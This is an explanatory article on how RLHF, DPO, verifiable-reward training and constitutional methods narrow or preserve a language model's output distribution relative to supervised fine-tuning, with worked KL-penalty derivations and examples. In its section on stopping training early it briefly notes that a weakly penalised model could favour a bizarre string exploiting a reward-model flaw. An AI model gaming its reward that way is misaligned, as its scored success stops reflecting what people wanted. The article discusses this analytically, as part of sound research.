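# How RLHF and Constitutional Training Change a Language Model's Output Distribution Compared with Supervised Fine-Tuning

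## What an output distribution is and how each training method acts on it

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers first train it on a very large body of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues a text roughly as its training text would have. Developers then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. This stage, called post-training, uses example answers for the model to imitate, and scores or preferences that separate better replies from worse ones.

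*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), shows how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The text from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model, names George W. Bush and then drifts to senators, gambling legislation and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Post-training has made one kind of continuation far more probable and nearly all others less probable. It can also remove variety that people would want to keep. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites earlier studies in which post-trained models expressed fewer perspectives and gave less varied replies. It is harder to say how much of this comes from training to imitate examples and how much from training to maximize scores, and the answer depends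 on how each changes the model's probabilities.

### From tokens to whole replies

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, conditional on all the text before it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

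A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18. If every token of a 200-token reply has probability 0.9, the whole reply has a probability below one in a billion, which is why researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying such small numbers. The output distribution for a given prompt is the set of probabilities of every possible reply, which sum to one. It is too large to write out unless replies are very short, but a researcher with access to the model can compute the exact probability of any particular reply or draw samples.

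Sampling usually involves settings that change the model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a fruit, and the model gives apple 50%, pear 30% and plum 20%. Temperature, written T, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and as T approaches zero, the probability of apple approaches 100%. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.75, plum is discarded, and apple and pear rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Top-p is useful because the model's estimates for improbable tokens are unreliable, and sampling from the full distribution eventually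 picks some of them. *EMTeC* (2024), a study of how people read machine-generated text, notes that the set of tokens kept often ranges from one word to a thousand, depending on the context.

Neither setting changes the model. A chatbot that answers "apple" a hundred times in a row may have learned to give "apple" all the probability. Or it may give "apple" 50% and two other answers 30% and 20%, but run at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely option. "Output distribution" therefore refers to the model's probabilities before any such setting is applied.

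### Cross-entropy, entropy and the two directions of KL

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower its average loss over the tokens in the training text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, a token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and a token given probability 0.01 has a loss of more than 6 bits. The average loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the model.

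Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

It is zero when one reply has all the probability. The 50/30/20 split has an entropy of 1.49 bits, and three equally likely fruits would have 1.58, the most that three options allow. Cross-entropy exceeds entropy by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out in its definitions:

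cross-entropy(data, model) = H(data) + KL(data || model)

KL(data || model) = Σ data(y) log₂ [data(y) / model(y)]

Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If half the people in the training text name apples, three in ten name pears and the rest name plums, a model that fits the data perfectly gives those answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, regardless of which fruit is better.

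Base models tend to be calibrated, meaning that the probability they give their answers agrees with how often the answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains this by considering a simple correction to a model's probabilities: multiply those above a threshold by some factor, then rescale them all to sum to one. If this lowers the loss, the model has not reached a minimum, and ordinary training should remove the error because a large network can easily learn the correction. The argument covers only this coarse kind of over- or underconfidence.

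A base model is a good but imperfect record of its training text, and its small errors per token add up over a page. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding* restates a 2020 result by Braverman and colleagues showing that a model whose average loss is close to the best possible can still, in the worst case, produce long generations with very different entropy from human text.

KL also depends on which distribution comes first. In this example, the fruit frequencies are the data, and a narrow model gives apple 98% and the other two fruits 1% each. The model's entropy is only 0.16 bits.

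| Quantity | Samples come from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(data \|\| model), forward KL | the data | 1.85 bits |
| KL(model \|\| data), reverse KL | the model | 0.86 bits |

Forward KL is large because half of the data consists of pears and plums, and the model gives each of them a very low probability. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, which rarely include either fruit, so the error adds little to the average. If the model drops pears and plums altogether, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises to exactly 1 bit. The penalty that restrains RLHF is a reverse KL, so it stays finite even when the model stops producing a reply altogether.

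### What supervised fine-tuning aims at

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with example answers, using the pretraining loss to raise the probability of those answers. Lambert lists the practical differences from pretraining: a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower, smaller batches, and a mask over the prompt, so that the model learns to predict only the answers. By the same algebra as before, SFT minimises forward KL from the example answers to the model.

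What that implies depends entirely on where the answers come from, and the single name "SFT" hides this.

When each prompt has one fixed answer, that answer's frequency in the data is 100% and any other answer's is 0%. Dierking and colleagues state that an unconstrained model then minimizes the loss by giving the fixed answer probability one. They also trained three models this way on two-option questions about cultural values, always labelling the same side as the answer (individualism over collectivism, for instance). Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models favoured the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about areas of life absent from the training set. The training used no rewards or preferences, but its labels were deliberately one-sided, unlike those in ordinary SFT data.

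When the answers come from a varied population, the target is that population's mixture of answers. If fifty people say apple, thirty say pear and twenty say plum, the target is the same 50/30/20 split as before, and SFT on their answers should preserve it. Most datasets fall between these two cases, because many people contribute but each prompt gets a single answer. A model that generalises across similar prompts will learn something like the mixture, but one that passes over the same examples many times can memorise the answer to each prompt, which brings it closer to the one-answer case.

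*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the SFT stage, OpenAI trained the model for 16 passes over contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but OpenAI continued because longer-trained models gave replies that human raters preferred and the reward model scored higher. It chose the final SFT model by reward-model score. The SFT model that later served as a baseline had therefore already been partly selected for scores, and was somewhat worse at predicting what a contractor would write.

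The answers can also come from another model, called a teacher. Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks, so this is now the usual case. The target is then the teacher's output distribution, as modified by the temperature and top-p used to generate the answers. If preference training has already narrowed the teacher's distribution, SFT passes that narrowing on to the student, even though the student is never trained on a reward. Some developers instead use knowledge distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's full next-token probabilities rather than on sampled text. A recent variant, on-policy distillation, samples from the student and minimises reverse KL to the teacher.

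### Training on preferences, tests and principles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of replies. At OpenAI, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then fitted a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single number r, using the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

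Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The next step uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring replies more probable, while a penalty proportional to KL(model || SFT model) limits how far the model moves from the SFT model. The SFT model stays fixed and is called the reference model. The penalty's weight is β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

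Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β × log(model(y) / reference(y)), the amount by which training has raised a reply's log-probability, as that reply's score s(y), and minimises

−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Training depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected reply's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to replies that appear nowhere in the data. The pairs also don't have to involve people. In the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model, answers from a large Qwen model were paired with answers from a tiny one, and the large model's answers were labelled as preferred.

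Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. If the check is pass or fail, all correct replies get the same reward, however they are worded.

In constitutional training, a model applies written principles either to revise answers for SFT or to choose the better of two answers for preference training. The principles determine what the revised answers and preference labels contain, but the losses are the ones already described. The effect on output probabilities therefore depends on whether the principles are used for SFT or for preference training.

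### From frequencies to scores

SFT and reward maximisation can lead an ideal learner to different output distributions even when both start from the same preferences. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer "apple" to "pear". After SFT on their favourites, the learner would output "apple" 73% of the time and "pear" 27% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model represents the same preferences by giving "apple" a reward one point higher. A learner that only maximises expected reward would then output "apple" every time, and would do so even if the gap were a hundredth of a point. *SuperHF* (2023) describes this limit as the model's entire probability mass on one optimal sequence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself creates this pressure, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. With the penalty,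 the optimal model keeps some probability on every reply that has nonzero probability under the reference model, in proportions that depend on β and the rewards.

A popular alternative explanation for narrowing is the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises forward KL, which is high when the model gives low probability to replies that are common in the data. Lambert derives that RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL towards a reward-weighted version of the reference model. Reverse KL can stay low even when the model settles on one cluster of replies, which is why RL is called "mode-seeking" and SFT "mode-covering".

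The direction of the KL divergence explains less than it seems to, because a model that ends up narrow may have had a narrow target. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) ties the contrast between the two directions to models that lack the capacity to represent the whole target, but a large language model choosing among three fruits has enough capacity. In a simple setting with a fixed list of options, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that both directions should arrive at the same distribution if training runs to the end. Reverse KL moves probability more aggressively along the way, sharply reducing the probability of options that are unlikely under the target. Direction can therefore matter a good deal when training stops early, as it generally does.

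Lambert summarises experiments that fit poorly with this simple account. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that RL made models forget less of their earlier abilities than SFT did. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models (R² = 0.96). RL had this advantage because it trained the model on its own samples, which keeps each update close to its existing behaviour. However, these experiments measured performance on earlier tasks, and a model can keep all its skills while answering every open-ended prompt in the same way.

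Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say one strength of RLHF is that models can go beyond modelling their training data and produce text that people rate more highly. Most users want this, but the model's probabilities may then stop being estimates of how likely a text is. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives two reasons this matters: a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most likely output is frequently poor, so methods that draw on the whole distribution can do substantially better. Each training method can therefore be examined for whether its probabilities still track how likely texts are or mostly favour the replies that score best.

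### Two baselines

Measuring how training changes a model's output distribution requires an earlier model as a baseline. This can be the base model, which has had no post-training, or the SFT model, from which preference training usually starts. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with both, but they measured which replies people preferred rather than how the output distributions differed.

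The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replies to some prompt have an entropy of 1.5 bits in the base model, 0.6 after SFT and 0.5 after RLHF. The RLHF model has lost two thirds of the base model's entropy, which a researcher might report as mode collapse, the concentration of replies on a few kinds. But it has lost only a sixth of the SFT model's entropy. The two-thirds loss is the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, so attributing it to RLHF alone would be a mistake.

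Neither the base model nor the SFT model is a neutral baseline. Some of a base model's variety is junk, like the text that followed "George W. Bush" in Lambert's example, and losing it does no harm. The SFT model reflects the answers it was trained on, whether those came from forty contractors or from a teacher model that had already gone through RLHF. And since the KL penalty usually measures distance from the SFT model, it does not help preserve anything that SFT has already removed. If SFT has made mentions of plums very rare, a model that never mentions them incurs almost no penalty.

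## Deriving the distribution that reward training with a KL penalty aims for

A little algebra gives the exact distribution that best balances reward against the KL penalty. No real training run reaches this distribution precisely, but deriving it helps distinguish two reasons a model can end up narrow. The best distribution under the objective may itself be narrow, or training may miss a broader one.

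### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of that reply, and R(y) for its reward. The prompt stays fixed. RLHF with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here log is the natural logarithm, though entropies below are still in bits. Both sums weight the replies by π(y), so they combine:

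J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − R(y)/β }

Since R(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), it can go inside the other logarithm as a divisor:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] }

This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their total Z, and define a distribution that does:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

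Replacing π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) with Z · π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J has exactly one maximum, at π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) both prove the result this way.

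*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same distribution with calculus, differentiating the objective with respect to each reply's probability, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, where π = π*, R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] has the same value for every reply, because otherwise moving a little probability from a reply with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise J.

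The rewards and β affect the target distribution only through the ratio of reward differences to β. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

### The reference model as prior, the reward as evidence

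Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a number that reflects how well the hypothesis fits new evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has this form. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the multiplier, and Z does the rescaling. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

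In this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. At β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is exp(R) raised to the tenth power, which is the update a Bayesian would make after ten independent pieces of equally strong evidence, although lowering β gives the developer no new information about what people like. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that using a very weak penalty amounts to treating the observation as absolute truth, while a strong penalty produces only a modest update.

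Without a KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text equally. They concede that for translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the best output.

They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward without a KL term produces degenerate models, while methods that minimise a divergence to a target work well without reinforcement learning. One can accept the formula without accepting this conclusion. They also admit that the Bayesian picture gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as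 Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The paper's lasting value is that it separates choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it, two steps that can each go wrong.

### Three names for a cat

Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name, and the reference model gives Max a probability of 0.6, Luna 0.3 and Biscuit 0.1. The reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 0.5. At β = 1, the formula multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward:

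- Max: 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.631
- Luna: 0.3 × 3.320 = 0.996
- Biscuit: 0.1 × 1.649 = 0.165

The total, Z, is 2.792, and dividing by it gives 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06. A smaller β exaggerates the same differences in reward.

| β | Max | Luna | Biscuit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 1.09 |
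| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000004 | almost 1 | about 10⁻³¹ | 0.0000001 |

Computing the objective confirms the row for β = 0.1. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 1.01 and no penalty, so it scores 1.01. Always answering "Luna" gets a reward of 1.2 minus a penalty of 0.12, for a score of 1.08. The distribution in the table scores 1.10, the highest of any distribution.

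At β = 1 the model has hardly changed, and at β = 0.01 it almost always gives the same answer. The rewards are the same at every β, and Luna's is only 0.2 higher than Max's. The model that maximizes the objective can therefore keep anywhere from all of the reference model's variety to almost none, depending on the β that developers choose.

### What reward gaps and ties do to the odds

Z cancels when one compares two replies, which makes the formula easier to use on real models. GX-Chen and colleagues build their analysis on this comparison:

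log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the choice of β determines how strongly the target distribution favors the higher-scoring one. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the reward difference divided by β is 100, so the higher-scoring reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Few people would trust a reward model to tell two good poems apart by a tenth of a point, but at this β that difference is enough to make the lower-scoring poem almost never appear.

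The formula also gives the value of β at which an unusual reply with a higher reward becomes as likely as a common one. For the cat's name, that is the reward gap, 0.2, divided by the logarithm of the reference odds, log 2, or about 0.29. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues used two clusters of good replies with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-scoring cluster was more likely under the reference. They predicted that the favored cluster would switch at about β = 0.132, and in the trained distribution it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Raising β preserves variety, but it brings back bad replies along with good ones. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 restores Max, but it also multiplies Biscuit's share by about 250.

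When two replies have equal rewards, the second term is zero, and the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model, whatever β is. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as mode collapse because they define a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward reply has a high probability. But the correct replies are as varied as they were under the reference model. Their title's claim that the objective is "designed to mode collapse" is right for unequal rewards with a small β. For tied rewards, it is more accurate to say that the objective preserves a narrowness already present in the reference model.

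Dymetman works out the tied case in full. As β falls towards zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, which he calls the filtered model. He also notes that one can compute β from a target accuracy. If the reference model is right half the time, the formula gives 73% accuracy at β = 1 and 99% at β of about 0.22, so lowering β further can add only about one percentage point.

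### Why nonzero probability is a weak guarantee

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, and argue that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. Their proof is that the exponential of a reward is always positive, so if the reference model gives every reply some probability, π* does too, and the model can't become deterministic.

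The premise is true, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. At β = 0.01, all three cat names keep a nonzero probability, yet Max would turn up only about four times in a billion samples. Juneja and colleagues note that π* concentrates near the highest-scoring replies as the penalty weight approaches zero. They trained with a KL weight of 0.01 and an entropy weight of 0.01, on rewards one point apart. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the two terms together, which divides the reward by the sum of the weights, here 0.02. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a reply's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

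Language models turn raw scores into probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, so they give every reply some probability with or without a KL penalty. A collapsed model does this too, so giving every reply some probability can't be what protects against collapse.

At the optimum, the KL penalty ensures that a reply keeps at least exp(−gap/β) of its reference probability, where the gap is the difference between its reward and the highest available. If all rewards lie within β of each other, every reply keeps at least about 37% of its reference probability. For a reply with a gap of 100β, the guaranteed fraction is only around 10⁻⁴⁴. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a low β can still cause collapse, while a high β holds the model close to a reference that fits human preferences less well.

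### Changing the direction of the penalty

Another proposal is to use forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), as the penalty, in the hope of protecting variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this objective too:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − R(y)]

Λ is set just above the highest reward so that the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, the probability of low-reward replies now falls in proportion to β instead of exponentially. For the cat's name, the probabilities at β = 0.1 are 0.25, 0.74 and 0.014, a little more varied than before. At β = 0.01 they are 0.03, 0.97 and 0.001. Max keeps far more probability than under the usual penalty, but Luna still makes up 97% of the replies. Replies with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions.

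The direction of the penalty changes the shape of the target without guaranteeing variety. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" also don't fit a model flexible enough to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a target that has two peaks. A single bell curve settles on one peak when fitted by reverse KL, but stretches across both when fitted by forward KL. When they give the model a separate probability for each option, both directions recover both peaks.

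*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that reinforcement learning loses variety because reverse KL is mode-seeking. In the paper's derivation, however, the target distribution shrinks to a single point at the highest reward, so a model that matched it would be narrow whichever direction of KL was used to train it.

Dymetman gives a better reason not to dismiss the direction of the KL divergence entirely, which is that even a large model may be unable to match some targets. To match the filtered model, a language model would have to predict, token by token, which openings lead to correct answers. If it can't, it can only approximate the filtered model, and reverse KL with a small β then favours narrow approximations. In his toy example there are three valid and two invalid replies. One candidate keeps nearly the right proportions among the valid replies but produces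 an invalid one 7% of the time. Another is invalid only 2% of the time but gives one valid reply 88% of the probability. Below a β of about 0.064, the narrow candidate scores higher because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its larger KL penalty. The filtered model would score higher than both if it were available.

The disagreement between the two papers is therefore about how closely real models can match π*. Neither simulations with a hundred options nor a toy example with five can settle that for models that write thousands of tokens. Forward KL to the filtered model would avoid this failure, but it is a different objective from the reward with a reversed penalty.

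### Training with no penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL term because, as Dymetman summarises the argument, it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. This sets β to zero, so with pass-or-fail rewards, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that gives a thousand different correct answers.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same tie, then considers the extreme points of the set of optimal solutions, each of which puts all probability on one correct reply. Collapse is therefore optimal, but this doesn't show that training will end there, because any mixture of correct replies is just as good. Which solution a model reaches depends on how it learns.

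*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* does this for a fixed list of outcomes and a model that improves in infinitely small steps. Its central equation is

rate of change of log (p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the rest. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but the equation multiplies it by 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. The more common answer therefore grows faster, its lead widens, and the next step favours it even more. Better exploration doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from weighting each reward by the probability of earning it.

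The paper calls collapse inevitable and the divergence exponential, which overstates the speed for tied answers. As the model improves and wrong answers disappear, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero, which slows the drift. If every reply were correct from the start, the odds between them wouldn't change. A KL penalty adds a term to the equation, although the paper presents the equation as independent of any such penalty. In the same idealised setting, the drift then stops when reward minus penalty is equal for all replies, which is the condition for π*.

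An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the drift matters in practice. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Under their formula, training should have left the odds between the two answers unchanged. Yet across several values of β, every run but one collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model was almost certain to say "1", these runs ended up narrower than the optimum. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that training can narrow a model beyond the target distribution, though it is weak evidence about the target itself.

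### Stopping early and estimating the penalty

Because developers usually end training early, a model can also stop short of a narrow optimum, between the reference model and π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. At the same divergence, the penalty gives a higher reward model score than early stopping does, but not a higher true reward.

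Stopping training early can help when β is tiny. In principle, π* then favours the text with the highest score, even if it is a bizarre string that exploits a flaw in the reward model and that the reference model would almost never write. Training raises the probability only of replies it samples, so it may never find that string. The formula is therefore a poor prediction for very rare replies, even if it works well for common ones.

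The penalty is also an approximation, because training code can't sum a KL divergence over every possible reply and instead estimates it from the tokens the model has just sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies the two most common estimates. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's probability, K1 is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both equal the true KL divergence on average, and K3 fluctuates less.

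Training, however, uses the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, depending on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations of estimate and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

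| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct on average | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero on average | unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average, whatever β the developer sets. Common implementations of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the dominant algorithm for RLVR, put K3 in the loss. At each position, K3's average gradient is that of forward KL, so a run described as using a reverse KL penalty may be moving toward the forward KL optimum derived above, a possibility GX-Chen and colleagues also mention. The RLHF recipe behind InstructGPT puts its penalty in the reward, which gives the intended gradient with K1.

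Shah and colleagues found that the unbiased combination also scored better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. These scores measure accuracy, and "collapsed" in the table means that training failed, so neither shows which combination keeps replies most varied. The results do mean that two papers with the same β may have trained on different objectives.

### How DPO can reach the wrong replies

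DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

R(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The term β log Z is the same for any two replies to one prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so one can replace the rewards with these log-ratios and fit the language model directly to human choices. Lanchantin and colleagues note that PPO and DPO therefore have the same optimal solution.

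That equivalence holds only with many comparisons that cover all the replies the model might give. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer the reply "Luna" to "Max". With many ratings of this pair, the loss is lowest when the difference in scores is 1, which is the value the Bradley–Terry model gives for a 73% preference. With a single rating in favour of "Luna", the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it, whatever the value of β.

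A more serious problem concerns replies that no pair contains. Take the reference probabilities from before, 0.6 for Max, 0.3 for Luna and 0.1 for Biscuit, and a dataset that only ever compares Luna with Max. Consider two possible results of training:

| Result | Max | Luna | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moves from Max to Luna | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Both fall and Biscuit rises | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

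In the top row, Luna's probability is twice its reference value and Max's is half. In the bottom row, Luna's is a fifth of its reference value and Max's is a twentieth. In both rows, the ratio of Luna's probability to Max's is four times its reference value, so the DPO loss is the same. But in the bottom row the model nearly always answers "Biscuit", which has the lowest reward and which no rater was asked about.

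This is likelihood displacement, the risk behind Lambert's observation that the probabilities of preferred and rejected replies often fall together. PPO has some protection against it, because a model that began answering "Biscuit" would sample that answer, receive its low reward and make it less likely. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples the answer, so the model can lose its old variety without gaining the replies people preferred. Neither the reward nor β in the formula for π* would predict this.

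### The target of supervised fine-tuning

SFT aims to match the mix of its example answers, whichever model training starts from. The target of the KL-penalised objective also depends on the reference model. It multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards and on β.

The two targets can agree. In the earlier fruit example, 73% of raters preferred "apple" to "pear", a reward gap of 1. If the reference model gives the two equal probability, the optimum at β = 1 is 73% apple, which is also the target of SFT on the raters' favourites. At β = 0.1, the optimum is 99.995% apple. If the reference model has already learned the 73/27 split from SFT, the reward multiplies those odds again, so the preference counts twice and the optimum is 88% apple even at β = 1.

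SFT can also aim for π*, since GX-Chen and colleagues show that minimising forward KL from π* to the model amounts to SFT on samples from π*. Sampling exactly from π* usually takes too much compute, but some methods approximate it by generating many replies, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them. If the replies come from the reference model and the reward is pass or fail, the passing replies follow Dymetman's filtered model, which π* approaches as β falls to zero. SFT on those replies and RLVR with a small penalty then have nearly the same target, so a difference in variety between the two trained models would have to come from how each was trained.

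## Setting up a fair comparison between training methods

A researcher has to know how each model was trained to tell which training method narrows a model's replies. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), the best-known early report of mode collapse, misidentified a training method. It compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given the question "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature didn't undo this. At 1.4 the answer about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent without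 becoming usefully varied.

Janus attributed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF, both in the post and in its original title. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) corrected this, reporting that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. A commenter then found the actual method, FeedME, in OpenAI's documentation. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the attribution.

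The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned its behavior from their samples.

According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI did train its next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model, which made a better comparison possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, compared a base model with both later models. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other two models'.

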